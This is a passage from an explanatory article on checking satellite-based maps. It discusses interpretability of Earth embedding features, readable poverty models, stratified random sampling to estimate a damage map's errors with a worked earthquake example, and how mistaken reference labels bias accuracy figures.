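A feature must be on for at least 30% of a class to reach the 65% threshold for alignment, even if it is never on outside that class. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is on for 1.6% of pixels. Few features can therefore match even one broad class such as forest, let alone several, whatever their directions. A feature that matches no group might represent something missing from the reference maps, or nothing a person would recognise.

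The features also vary over much shorter distances than the original numbers, with a median of 20 to 33 kilometres instead of 1,240. The median for random directions was 23 kilometres, so this difference also came mostly from sparsity.

The strongest features may be the least helpful to an auditor. In the AlphaEarth model, six of the 1,024 features accounted for 40% of the total squared activity, and these mainly reflected which part of the world a pixel was in. The training loss encourages this because 91% of the variation in the embeddings is between squares and only 9% is within them. One concept can then be split among several regional features, so an auditor looking for "forest" might find a feature that responds to tropical forest and assume that it also covers forest in Canada.

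### Two trial uses

Benson and colleagues first tried using the features to divide broad classes into finer ones. They picked three features that responded to woody vegetation and looked at the 2,000 squares where each was most active. For one feature, 80% of these squares had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or cool continental climate. The third was most active in dry savanna and shrubland.

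Such divisions could help ecologists because nobody had to label the types in advance. But climate and vegetation change gradually across the globe, so almost any compact region will look distinctive. The researchers also divided forest squares among up to six features and compared the result with 50 random divisions into compact regions of the same sizes. The features didn't match maps of vegetation and ecological regions significantly better than the random divisions. Features from the autoencoder with random directions were at least as concentrated in single climates, although they covered less of each climate zone. The tropical feature, for example, missed the Congo basin.

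The second use was flagging unfamiliar pixels, where a model is more likely to be wrong. A common approach, the area of applicability, measures how far a pixel's embedding is from those in the training data. This can mislead if one number in the embedding stands for two things. For example, if the same number is high for both water and trees, the method might fail to flag a lake as unfamiliar to a canopy height model trained on forest. Features that each stand for one thing should avoid this problem.

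The researchers calculated the average distance from a new pixel $x$ to its five nearest training pixels $x_1, \dots, x_5$:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x_{ij})^2}$$

Here $x_j$ is the pixel's $j$-th number, either from the embedding or from the autoencoder's features, and $w_j$ is larger for numbers that matter more to the prediction. They then checked whether pixels with larger distances had larger errors. In each of 88 tests, they held out 1,000 places and trained a model on the 12,000 nearest places beyond a gap that varied from test to test.

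For canopy height, the features ranked the errors better than AlphaEarth's original numbers in 77 of the 88 tests, and better than TESSERA's in 75. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship, typically rose by about 0.2. For ground elevation, the features did better in 41 tests on AlphaEarth and 49 on TESSERA, about what chance would produce. On AlphaEarth, an untrained random sparse code improved the canopy height ranking as much as the trained autoencoder did. On TESSERA, it improved the ranking about a third as much.

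The new method wasn't consistently more cautious either. When the researchers held out Europe, it flagged 526 of 6,910 pixels that the original method had accepted, but it also accepted 271 that the original method had flagged. They suggest running both methods and first checking the places where the two disagree.

Neither method can detect a change in how a building's appearance relates to its damage. If buildings in a new city tend to collapse at the ground floor while the roof stays whole, but otherwise look like those in the training data, their embeddings will be close to those of undamaged buildings. Only labels from the new city would reveal the difference.

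Benson and colleagues conclude that neither use is reliable enough yet for practical work. Because yearly embeddings blur sudden damage, the earthquake agency would have to train an autoencoder on its own damage network. If one feature followed haze, analysts could set it to zero and see which flags changed. That would test whether the network relies on the feature. The studies of satellite embeddings haven't yet run this kind of test.

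### Naming what the features mean

Someone still has to decide what each feature means. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) looked for nameable concepts in location encoders, networks that take only a latitude and longitude and return an embedding. The encoders were trained on different sources, including Flickr photographs, Sentinel-2 images and climate records.

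The team trained sparse autoencoders on three encoders and looked at images of the places where the features were most active. In the encoder trained on climate records, one feature responded to Amazon rainforest and another to Australian desert, but a third responded to both farmland and desert around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. When the team used tourist photographs instead of satellite images, the top pictures for one Middle Eastern feature showed a wedding canopy and a dance. The encoder was not trained on photographs, so this feature probably represents a region, and the pictures show what people photographed there.

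Some of the autoencoders' features also responded to visual artefacts in Sentinel-2 images around Greenland. An auditor would want to find data faults like these, and the autoencoders revealed them without anyone labelling the artefacts first.

The team's second method started with a fixed vocabulary. It turned each word into an embedding and looked for a small set of words whose weighted sum came close to the embedding of a place. For the Sahara, with a vocabulary of about 200 words, the method produced "desert" and "wadi" (a dry riverbed) for the encoder trained on Flickr photographs, and "orchard" and "butte" for the one trained on Sentinel-2 images.

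Saharan oases have orchards, but "orchard" is a poor description of the whole desert. The word list included "desert", so the error could be in the embedding or in the link between words and places. For the Sentinel-2 encoder, the team had to build this link by training a text network on 10.5 million satellite images with captions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An auditor who saw "orchard" would have to investigate both the text network and GPT-4o, which are also opaque, before blaming the encoder.

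The words also left out most of the embedding. For the Sentinel-2 encoder, the cosine similarity between the embeddings and their reconstructions from the 200 words averaged 0.32 (1 is a perfect match in direction) over random places on land. Squaring that gives about 0.10, so the words typically accounted for roughly a tenth of the embedding's squared length. The method always returns the best combination it can find, so its output looks like a description even when the fit is poor.

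### The case for a readable model

A readable model doesn't need this kind of interpretation afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Her examples of where readable models might replace opaque ones come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

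A separate explanation of the damage network must differ from it somewhere, because one that matched it on every possible image would have to be as complicated as the network itself. A simple rule that agreed with the network on 95% of the city's 100,000 buildings would still give the wrong account of the other 5,000, nearly as many as the map's 5,600 errors. A household told that its building was left off the list because "debris covers less than 30% of the outline" couldn't be sure that this was the network's actual reason. If the rule itself made the decision, the household could dispute it with a photograph showing more debris.

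Readable models may also be nearly as accurate as opaque ones. D'Amour's team found that training can produce many different networks with nearly the same accuracy. If so many rules work about equally well, one of them may be simple enough to read, although all the good rules for a particular task could be complicated.

Readable models are harder to build from images. A model that predicts loan defaults can use income and debt, which people already understand. A damage map starts with pixels, and a short formula based on the brightness of individual pixels is no easier to understand than a neural network. Someone first has to turn the pixels into quantities that people can name.

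### Poverty maps from counts of objects

Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, predicted average daily consumption per person in 320 Ugandan villages and neighbourhoods, using a survey of 2,716 households from 2011–12. They trained a network to find objects such as buildings, trucks and boats, then predicted consumption from the object counts rather than directly from the images.

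They had no labelled objects from Uganda, so they trained the detector on xView, a public collection of satellite images from around the world with about a million labelled objects. They then ran it on 30-centimetre images of a 10-kilometre square around each village and found 768,404 objects, or about 2,400 per square. For each type of object $\ell$, one version of their method adds up the detector's confidence scores $s_k$ instead of simply counting:

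$$m_\ell = \sum_{k\,:\,\text{type}(k) = \ell} s_k$$

A truck with a score of 0.9 then counts for more than a blurry shape with a score of 0.3. Other versions used plain counts or gave larger objects more weight. With weighted counts, the predictions accounted for 53.9% of the variation in consumption between villages. The researchers report that this was 31% better than existing benchmarks, which implies an earlier figure of about 41%.

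A follow-up, *Efficient Poverty Mapping from High Resolution Remote Sensing Images* (Ayush et al., 2021), reduced the cost by training a system to look at free, blurry images first and decide where to buy sharp ones. The system beat earlier benchmarks with 80% fewer sharp images. But because a learned system chooses where to count objects, an official who can read the counts may not know why it skipped a particular area.

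An official can at least question a count. If a model predicts high consumption in a village because of 40 trucks, someone who knows the area may point out that the trucks belong to a quarry whose owners live elsewhere. Such local knowledge matters because the same object can mean different things in different places. A boat may indicate wealth on one lake and subsistence fishing on another.

Recent poverty-mapping studies often report accuracy of 70–90%, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*. In *A perspective on the interpretability of poverty maps derived from Earth Observation*, Watmough, Brockington and colleagues (2025) warn that models can look precise while missing what life is like on the ground, and they call for greater transparency. This is a good reason to choose variables whose local meaning people can check,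 such as roofing material in a district where poorer families use thatch. *Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction* (2022), a review of the field, also treats domain knowledge as the basis for learning anything new about poverty from such models.

Local variables may not work elsewhere, though. A model that relies on thatched roofs in one district may be useless in the next, where even the poorest houses have metal roofs. A government that wants to rank every district in the country needs either variables that mean much the same thing everywhere, or a separate model for each region and enough survey data to fit them all.

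### Whether readable models give up accuracy

Ayush and colleagues present their result as evidence that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from 320 places in one country. Although their model beat an earlier benchmark, an opaque network trained on the same images might still be more accurate.

The autoencoder results are mixed as well. Benson and colleagues predicted canopy height in Europe almost as well from sparse features as from AlphaEarth's original numbers. When they trained on Europe and predicted canopy height in the rest of the world, the sparse features accounted for 14–24% of the variation, compared with 34% for the original numbers. The features that best matched a single concept were also worse at detecting it than the best original numbers.

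In the earthquake example, a less accurate model would miss more destroyed buildings. If a readable rule found 60% of them instead of 69%, the relief list would omit another 1,040 buildings, and those households might not prefer a rule they could read. But they could appeal against a readable rule more easily, and some would get onto the list that way. Rudin's argument is most convincing when the two models are about equally accurate, and the agency can find out whether they are only by building both and testing them on the same buildings.

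### Readable counts from an opaque detector

The object counts in Uganda came from a neural network that nobody can read, and it missed many objects. On the xView test images, its average recall, the share of real objects it finds, was 62% for buildings and 56% for trucks. On ten images from Uganda that the researchers labelled by hand, it was about 50% for buildings and 45% for trucks. The network almost never detected construction sites correctly, even on xView.

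Missing half the trucks does little harm if the detector misses the same share everywhere, because the poverty model can give each detected truck more weight, but it does matter if the share varies. Suppose the model predicts daily consumption as $1.60 plus $0.04 for each detected truck, and two areas have 20 trucks each. The detector finds nine trucks in the first area, which is open country, so the model predicts $1.96. It finds only five in the second, where trees hide more of them, so the model predicts $1.80. The poverty line that Ayush and colleagues cite is $1.90, so the difference in tree cover puts the two areas on opposite sides of it.

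But this error is much easier to find than one in a network that predicts poverty directly from pixels. A person can check the detector by counting the trucks in an image, but can't tell from an image whether a village's consumption is $1.96. Ten images are too few to compare wooded areas with open ones, but labelling a few hundred would be far cheaper than another household survey.

The earthquake agency could divide its task in the same way. One network could outline the debris around each building, and laser measurements from before and after the earthquake could show how far the roof had dropped. A simple rule would then flag a building if debris covered more than 30% of its outline or the roof had dropped by more than 1.5 metres. Haze could still confuse the debris network. But listing the inputs makes it easy to see whether they include height, which could reveal many of the buildings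 whose lower floors collapsed under an intact roof. With a single opaque network, the agency might not realise that it needed this measurement.

### Names that promise too much

A familiar name can make a quantity seem better understood than it is. In the Ugandan maps, "trucks" means the trucks that the detector found in a 10-kilometre square. The researchers needed such large squares because the survey had shifted each village's published location by up to 5 kilometres in each direction to protect privacy. Many of the trucks may have had no connection to the surveyed households. Even if trucks predict consumption well, bringing more trucks to a village might not make anyone richer.

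Named inputs don't guarantee a readable rule either. Ayush and colleagues tried both linear models, which give each type of object one weight, and boosted decision trees. A boosted model adds up the answers of many small trees, often hundreds, so the effect of one more truck can depend on the number of buildings, boats and other objects. An official would know the model's inputs but might still need a separate explanation of how it used them.

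The risk is greater with sparse autoencoders because people name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the places where each one is most active. Suppose a feature in the damage network is active on 1,000 buildings. An analyst looks at the top 20, sees rubble in all of them and names the feature "rubble". The other 980 might include 300 construction sites. A random sample of 50 from all 1,000 would contain about 15 construction sites, and the analyst would probably choose a different name.

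Names can still help people find faults, as they seem to have done with the dog classifier described earlier, but there the list of names included the planted fault. If nobody at the earthquake agency had thought to list haze, the same kind of explanation would have divided the effect of haze among rubble, roofs and shadow.

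## Estimating a map's errors from a random sample

An agency can estimate how often its damage map is wrong without knowing how the network works. It picks buildings at random, sends crews to see which were destroyed, and compares their findings with the map.

### Why the network's rule doesn't matter

Let $y_u = 1$ if building $u$ is destroyed and $y_u = 0$ if it is standing. Before the draw, the agency decides how likely each building is to enter the sample. This is the building's inclusion probability, $\pi_u$. After the visits, the agency adds up $1/\pi_u$ for every destroyed building in the sample $s$:

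$$\hat{D} = \sum_{u \in s} \frac{y_u}{\pi_u}$$

A destroyed building that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 buildings. If the agency could repeat the draw many times, building $u$ would appear in a fraction $\pi_u$ of the samples and add $y_u/\pi_u$ each time, so on average it would add $y_u$. The average estimate is therefore the true number of destroyed buildings. The result doesn't depend on how the network works, because the only randomness comes from the draw, which the agency controls.

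The agency could also get a total by adding up the network's scores for all 100,000 buildings. That total would be right only if the scores matched the real rates of destruction, which is an assumption about the model. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) therefore doesn't accept the algorithm's own uncertainty figures as an assessment of accuracy. These guidelines, written for the international committee of agencies that run Earth-observing satellites, describe a map without an accuracy assessment as an untested hypothesis.

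The argument works only for a probability sample. According to Stehman and Foody, in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, this means that the inclusion probability must be known for every place in the sample and greater than zero for every place in the region. If crews can't visit the hillside district, its buildings have an inclusion probability of zero and are left out of the sum, and extra visits elsewhere won't make up for them.

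The probabilities can be unequal. The agency can deliberately sample far more flagged buildings than chance would give it, as long as it accounts for this in the calculation. Stehman and Foody call it a myth that a sample should contain each class in its true proportion.

### Drawing, labelling and calculating

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) divides an assessment into the sampling design, the response design and the analysis. It recommends looking at the map first, to reject it if it is unusable and correct obvious errors before spending money on a sample.

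The sampling design is the procedure for choosing places. The simplest design draws buildings from a list with equal probability. In a stratified design, the agency divides the buildings into groups, called strata, and draws separately from each. The map's classes make good strata because a destroyed building is much more likely to be among the flagged ones.

Sampling whole city blocks saves travel, but neighbouring buildings tend to share errors. If the agency visits $m$ buildings per block and the correlation between buildings in a block is $\rho$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 10 buildings per block and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 500 buildings give only as much information as about 179 drawn separately.

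The agency shouldn't try to avoid this by discarding buildings that lie close together. Stehman and Foody explain that correlation between neighbours doesn't bias the estimates, but discarding or moving points changes the inclusion probabilities in ways that are hard to calculate.

The response design is the rule for labelling each sampled place and deciding whether the map agrees. The agency has to decide whether a building with half its roof missing counts as destroyed, and how to label one that fell in an aftershock a week after the satellite image was taken. Olofsson and colleagues require the reference labels to be considerably more accurate than the map, and crews on the ground can usually provide labels that good. Stehman and Foody suggest having two or more people label some of the same places, without seeing the map's answer, to check that their labels are consistent.

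The analysis has to match the way the agency drew the sample. If it used strata, it needs the formulas for strata.

### The earthquake example, worked through

The agency draws 500 of the 10,000 flagged buildings and 500 of the 90,000 unflagged ones. Crews find that 400 of the first group and 20 of the second are destroyed.

| | Visited | Found destroyed | Share destroyed | Buildings in stratum | Estimated destroyed |
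|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 20 | 4% | 90,000 | 3,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | | 100,000 | 11,600 |

If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ buildings and crews find a share $\hat{p}_h$ of its sample destroyed, the estimate is

$$\hat{D} = \sum_h N_h \hat{p}_h = 10{,}000 \times 0.80 + 90{,}000 \times 0.04 = 11{,}600$$

This is a shorter form of the earlier sum. Each flagged building in the sample represents 20 buildings, and each unflagged one represents 180.

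Another draw would have given a different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between draws, and with $n_h$ visits in stratum $h$ it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2 \, \frac{\hat{p}_h (1 - \hat{p}_h)}{n_h - 1}}$$

The flagged stratum adds about 32,000 to the sum and the unflagged stratum about 623,000. The square root of the sum is about 810, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±1,600, or roughly 10,000 to 13,200 destroyed buildings. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true number. In this invented example the crews found exactly the true shares, but a real estimate would often be off by several hundred buildings.

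The same visits can also be used to estimate the map's accuracy. User's accuracy for the destroyed class is 80%, ±3.5 percentage points. Producer's accuracy is 8,000 / 11,600, or 69%, with a wider interval of about ±9 points because the estimate depends heavily on the 20 destroyed buildings in the unflagged sample.

An analyst who ignored the strata would get very different numbers. Crews found that 420 of the 1,000 sampled buildings were destroyed, which would suggest 42,000 for the whole city. Producer's accuracy would appear to be 400 / 420, or 95%. Stehman and Foody warn against reporting raw counts from samples like this one, which has equal numbers of buildings from strata of very different sizes. They also advise against the kappa coefficient, a score that many map assessments report, because they consider its adjustment for chance agreement unnecessary and wrong.

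The map's quality affects the width of the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. If the network had flagged 10,000 buildings at random, each stratum would contain about 11.6% destroyed buildings, and the estimate would still be right on average, with an interval of about ±2,500. Without a map, a simple random sample of 1,000 buildings would give an interval of about ±2,000. The real map narrows this to ±1,600, even though it misses nearly a third of the destroyed buildings.

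Buildings that crews can't reach can add more uncertainty to the estimate than random sampling does. Suppose rubble blocks the way to 50 of the 500 sampled unflagged buildings, and crews find 18 of the other 450 destroyed. The estimate for the whole stratum is then about 3,240 destroyed buildings if all 50 are standing, and about 12,240 if all 50 have collapsed. The true number is probably nearer the lower figure, but streets are most likely to be blocked where the damage is worst. Olofsson and colleagues ask assessors to report how much of the sample they couldn't label. Replacing each unreachable building with the nearest accessible one would hide this uncertainty.

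### Why counting flags gives a biased total

The map's own count is 10,000 destroyed buildings, 1,600 below the truth. In general,

$$\text{mapped count} = \text{true count} + \text{false alarms} - \text{misses}$$

and here $10{,}000 = 11{,}600 + 2{,}000 - 3{,}600$. The count is right only if false alarms and misses happen to be equal. It also looks exact, since the agency has counted every flag and there is no sampling error to report. The sample's 11,600 comes with a wide interval, but the uncertainty is out in the open and more visits will reduce it. Counting the same flags again, or mapping the city in smaller pixels, won't necessarily bring false alarms and misses into balance.

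The map's count also depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, the agency raised the count from 10,000 to 12,000 by lowering the threshold, although the number of destroyed buildings stayed the same. An official could raise or lower the total by moving the threshold, but a sample-based estimate would be the same on average whichever map supplied the strata.

The bias can be much larger when the class is rare. Suppose a region of 1 million hectares has lost 10,000 hectares of forest, and a map correctly marks 80% of that loss but also marks 2% of the remaining 990,000 hectares as lost. The map shows 8,000 hectares of real loss and 19,800 hectares of false loss. The total, 27,800 hectares, is nearly three times the true area, even though the map's overall accuracy is 97.8%.

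Tyukavina and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the area of a class from the reference sample instead of counting pixels. Olofsson and colleagues recommended the same in 2014, and Freie Universität Berlin's tutorial *Area Adjusted Accuracies* includes a script that reproduces their calculations. This takes little extra work for anyone who has already assessed the map, because the same sample can be used for both.

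However, a better total doesn't improve the relief list. The agency now knows to budget for about 11,600 destroyed buildings, but the sample identifies only 20 of the 3,600 that the map missed.

### Choosing the sample size

For a single percentage, Stehman and Foody give the usual formula

$$n = \frac{z^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected share, $d$ is the acceptable margin on either side and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the agency expects a user's accuracy of 80% and wants a margin of 5 points, it needs 246 flagged buildings. At an expected accuracy of 50%, the hardest case, it needs 384. Since nobody knows $p$ in advance, they suggest trying several values.

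A sample of 384 buildings gives nearly the same margin of error in a city of 10,000 buildings as in one of 10 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many visits, and even a small margin can cover many buildings. One percentage point of the unflagged stratum is 900 buildings, and an estimate with that margin takes about 1,475 visits.

The best way to divide the visits depends on which estimate the agency most needs to be precise. The interval for the number of buildings destroyed is narrowest when each stratum's share of the visits is proportional to $N_h \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. With 1,000 visits, that means visiting about 185 flagged and 815 unflagged buildings. This division narrows the interval for the number destroyed from about ±1,600 to ±1,340, but widens the interval for user's accuracy from ±3.5 points to nearly ±6.

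Most of the uncertainty comes from the misses, because each one that crews find adds 180 buildings to the estimate. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. One approach is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged buildings have scores just below the threshold, and 2,400 of the 3,600 misses are among them. If the agency made these buildings a separate stratum and gave it 150 of the 500 visits, the interval would shrink to about ±1,300 with no extra visits. Sampling more heavily near the threshold wouldn't help with buildings whose lower floors collapsed under an intact roof, because the network would probably give most of them low scores.

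### Why a benchmark's test split is usually no substitute

Often the only evidence of accuracy a mapmaker has is a high score on a test split, the labelled data that developers hold back from training. This is especially true of benchmarks, the public datasets that researchers use to compare models. Collecting new labels seems wasteful when the test split already has them.

One problem is that user's accuracy depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 destroyed and 1,000 standing buildings, and the network makes errors at the same rates as in the earthquake city. It finds 69% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 2.3% of the standing ones. That gives 690 correct flags and 23 false ones, so user's accuracy is 97%. In the city it is only 80%, because there are nearly eight standing buildings for every destroyed one, which means more false flags for each correct one.

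An analyst who knows the true mix can correct for this by reweighting the results, but no similar correction exists for the choice of places. Labelled images usually come from cities where a disaster had happened, where good images existed, or where someone had a reason to label them. Most buildings in the new city had no chance of being in the benchmark, so its score can't guarantee how accurate the model is on them.

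The test also measures the network's errors, not those of the finished map. The agency may have averaged scores over building outlines, changed the threshold and deleted flags on water, and each step changes the errors. A sample drawn from the finished map reflects all these changes.

A test split can be enough to estimate a map's errors if the developers drew it as a probability sample of the area to be mapped and kept it out of training. If they also used it to choose the threshold or the best of several networks, the score will be somewhat too favourable, and they need a fresh sample for the final map.

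### Assessments of published maps

Stehman and Foody note that regional and global land-cover maps disagree over much of the area they cover. Software makes it easy to produce more maps, so the number available doesn't show which to trust.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, has made a global map of forest cover in 2020, with 10-metre pixels. The map supports checks under an EU law against importing goods from recently deforested land, although companies don't have to use it. For the JRC's *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020*, experts from inside and outside the centre interpreted 21,752 sample units. Overall accuracy was 91%, but 18% of the area mapped as forest was not forest.

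The second figure matters more to a farmer, because if the map shows forest in 2020 on land that was already a farm, crops growing there today may look like evidence of recent clearing. The assessment gives good reason not to reject a supplier based on the map alone. The outside experts made the assessment somewhat more independent, but the JRC was still assessing its own map.

With more than 20,000 units, chance has little effect on the worldwide figures. A simple random sample of that size would have estimated overall accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. But the figures for a single area could be very different, and the false-alarm rate for forest in one coffee-growing district could be 5% or 50%. Tyukavina and colleagues advise anyone using a global map in one country or region to assess its accuracy again there. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in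 Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) takes this regional approach, comparing the cropland in existing maps.

Many published assessments are hard to evaluate. Stehman and Foody cite a review of one type of map assessment in which only a third of 209 articles described how the researchers had chosen the sample. They recommend publishing the sample locations before anyone collects labels, so that outsiders can see whether the assessors later moved or dropped any.

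### The EU's yearly check on farm monitoring

Sampling is a legal requirement in the EU's farm payment system, a large user of satellite monitoring. The EU pays farmers partly by the hectare, and each member state runs an Area Monitoring System that uses satellite images to check whether fields meet the conditions for payment. Slides from the European Environment Agency (EEA) show how this works for a field declared as wheat. The software looks for growth, ripening and harvest in the year's images, then gives the field a traffic-light colour. Green means that the images confirm the declared crop, and yellow means that they are inconclusive and someone may need to follow up. In an example with 1,900 parcels, 20 are yellow.

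Some of these systems use simple rules, but opacity is a concern where states use machine learning. Slides in EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023) list a lack of transparency as a problem, since people see AI results as impossible for humans to understand. EuroGeographics, an association of national mapping agencies, suggests at least showing farmers the images, and the slides also mention compulsory visual checks on a sample of parcels.

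The European Commission set the rules for these checks in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022) and amended them with effect from January 2026 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026). Each state must examine a representative sample of parcels every year. The sample must cover every area-based payment scheme with at least one condition that the monitoring system can check. Assessors compare the system's decisions with conclusive images from the same year, or visit the farm when necessary.

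They report how many hectares the wrong decisions affected. They also count the parcels where the system found a breach and the parcels that actually broke the conditions after the deadline for farmers to amend their applications. The hectare figure matters because the two counts could match by accident. If the system wrongly rejected 100 sound parcels and missed 100 faulty ones, the counts would be equal despite 200 wrong decisions.

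A state that finds deficiencies must propose remedies, which can include farm visits where monitoring was inconclusive, and may have to give details in the following year's report. The article on this check doesn't set an error rate at which a state must stop using its system. The European Commission has been stricter with the register of farm parcels. Every year since 2010, it and the member states have checked a sample of the register against quality thresholds.

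When a state's monitoring detects an unintentional breach of environmental or farming standards, the 2022 regulation allows a reduced penalty of no less than 0.5% of the farmer's payments, or €100 on payments of €20,000.

Before the 2026 amendment, assessors checked all the conditions for payment on the sampled parcels. They now check only those the system can monitor. The Commission reasonably wanted to reduce farm visits and the burden on farmers. The narrower check still measures how well the system monitors those conditions, but a low error rate no longer covers the conditions that satellites can't observe. The regulation also requires a "representative" sample without specifying its size or the inclusion probabilities. The validity of the result depends on how each state draws the sample, and the Commission provides technical guidance on this.

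### Cost, rare classes and averages

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend setting aside at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for assessing accuracy. In the earthquake city, a crew that can inspect 20 buildings a day would need 50 days for the sample, and ten crews would need a week. Half the visits would be to buildings that the map shows as standing, while people were still waiting for help at flagged ones. The agency could begin with 100 buildings in each stratum and add more later. The first interval for the total would be wide, about ±3,500, but the agency would find out quickly if user's accuracy was closer to 40% than 80%.

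Rare errors are hard to measure even with a large sample. Suppose a much better network missed only 180 of the 90,000 unflagged buildings, or 0.2%. A sample of 500 would contain one of them on average and none 37% of the time. Since each one found adds 180 to the estimate, the agency could easily estimate 0, 180 or 360 missed buildings, depending largely on luck.

Reference labels can also be wrong, particularly when people make them from images. When they are, the estimate measures how well the map agrees with the labels rather than with what is on the ground.

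A citywide average can hide where the errors are. If all 3,600 misses are in the hillside district, which has 12,000 unflagged buildings, the sample will still give about 4% for the city. About 67 of the 500 sampled buildings would be in that district, and crews would find about 20 of those destroyed and none elsewhere, so plotting the results on a map would show the pattern. But a neighbourhood with 1,000 unflagged buildings would have only five or six in the sample. Even if a fifth of those 1,000 buildings had been destroyed, there would be about a one in three chance that the sample included none of the destroyed ones.

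## When the reference labels are themselves made by eye

In the earthquake example, crews visited every building in the sample. For most large maps, people label the sampled places by looking at images instead. *Quality control and assessment of interpreter consistency* (Pengra, Stehman and colleagues, 2019) explains why a US Geological Survey project did this. The project maps land cover across the contiguous United States for every year since 1985. Sending crews to a large random sample of the country would cost too much, and nobody can visit a field as it was in 1985.

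Damage maps often rely on images too. *HASTE* (2026) describes a platform for mapping damaged buildings after disasters. For its validation reports, people labeled damage by looking at images, except where field data existed, as in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. The reported accuracy therefore mostly measures agreement with an expert's reading of the images, and those labels miss damage under an intact roof.

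Random sampling still selects places fairly, but the formulas for estimating errors assume that every label is right. Wrong labels can make a map look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the person labeling the images and the network make mistakes on the same buildings.

### Mistakes the reader shares with the network

Suppose the agency has no crews to spare, so an expert labels the 1,000 sampled buildings from the satellite images that the network used. The expert gets all 500 flagged buildings right. Among the 500 unflagged ones, 20 are destroyed, but 15 of these collapsed at the lower floors and still have an intact roof. The expert recognises only the other five. That is 1% of the unflagged sample instead of 4%, and the stratified estimate becomes

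$$\hat{D} = 10{,}000 \times 0.80 + 90{,}000 \times 0.01 = 8{,}900$$

The true total is 11,600, so a budget based on this estimate would be 23% too low. The measured omission rate is 900 / 8,900, or 10%, but the map misses 31% of the destroyed buildings.

The confidence interval does not account for errors in the labels. It runs from about 8,000 to 9,800, or about ±860, and is roughly half as wide as the interval from the crews' visits. Every random sample labelled this way would have the same fault, so labelling ten times as many buildings would only narrow the interval to about ±270 around the wrong number.

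Labels like these can also lead the agency to choose the worse of two networks. Suppose a second network uses laser measurements of roof height, and flags the same 10,000 buildings as the first plus the 2,700 destroyed ones that the expert can't recognise. Its true user's accuracy is 10,700 / 12,700, or 84%. Measured against the expert's labels, the extra 2,700 would be false alarms and its user's accuracy would be 63%, well below the first network's 80%.

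In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (2024) expects it to be common for labels and maps to share mistakes, because people often label from images similar to those used to make the map. He simulated the effect with labels, based on a published water map, that were correct for 96% of the water and almost never wrong about land. Judged against these labels, a map that found 85% of the water appeared to find nearly 89%.

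Stehman and Foody accept labels from the same images as the map if people produce them by a better procedure, such as studying each sampled place closely. This is reasonable if the image shows enough to label the place correctly and the network failed to use it. A better procedure doesn't help with a collapsed ground floor that no overhead image shows.

### Mistakes unrelated to the network's

Readers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the network, such as clicking on the wrong building or misjudging a roof when tired. These mistakes go in both directions, but they don't cancel out when one class is rare.

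Let $p$ be the true share of destroyed buildings in a group, $a$ the share of destroyed buildings that the reader labels correctly, and $b$ the share of standing buildings that the reader labels correctly. The share that the reader labels as destroyed is then

$$q = a\,p + (1 - b)(1 - p)$$

Suppose the reader is right about 95% of destroyed buildings and 95% of standing ones. Among the 90,000 unflagged buildings, a reader this accurate would label 180 of the 3,600 destroyed ones as standing and 4,320 standing ones as destroyed. The estimated share of destroyed buildings would then rise from 4% to 8.6%. The table compares the average results of the three ways of labelling.

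| | Crews | Expert who misses intact roofs | Reader with unrelated 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share destroyed, flagged buildings | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Share destroyed, unflagged buildings | 4% | 1% | 8.6% |
| Estimated number destroyed | 11,600 | 8,900 | 15,440 |
| User's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Producer's accuracy | 69% | 90% | 50% |

The same map appears to find 90% of the destroyed buildings when scored against one set of labels and 50% when scored against another. Real labels usually contain both kinds of mistake, which may partly offset each other, and the labels alone don't show which kind is larger.

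The distortion grows as the class becomes rarer. Foody simulated a map with a producer's accuracy of 85% for both classes. When the mapped class was very rare and the label errors were unrelated to the map's errors, the measured producer's accuracy for that class fell to 15%. Nearly every place labelled as the class was then mislabelled. The map also assigned about 15% of these places to the class, because that is its error rate for places outside the class. With labels that were 86% accurate, a class covering 1% of the area appeared to cover 14.7%.

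Foody points out that making reference labels more accurate than the map, as is usually advised, doesn't remove the bias. In the earthquake table, the bias remains even though a reader who is right 95% of the time is slightly more accurate than the map.

### How often trained readers disagree

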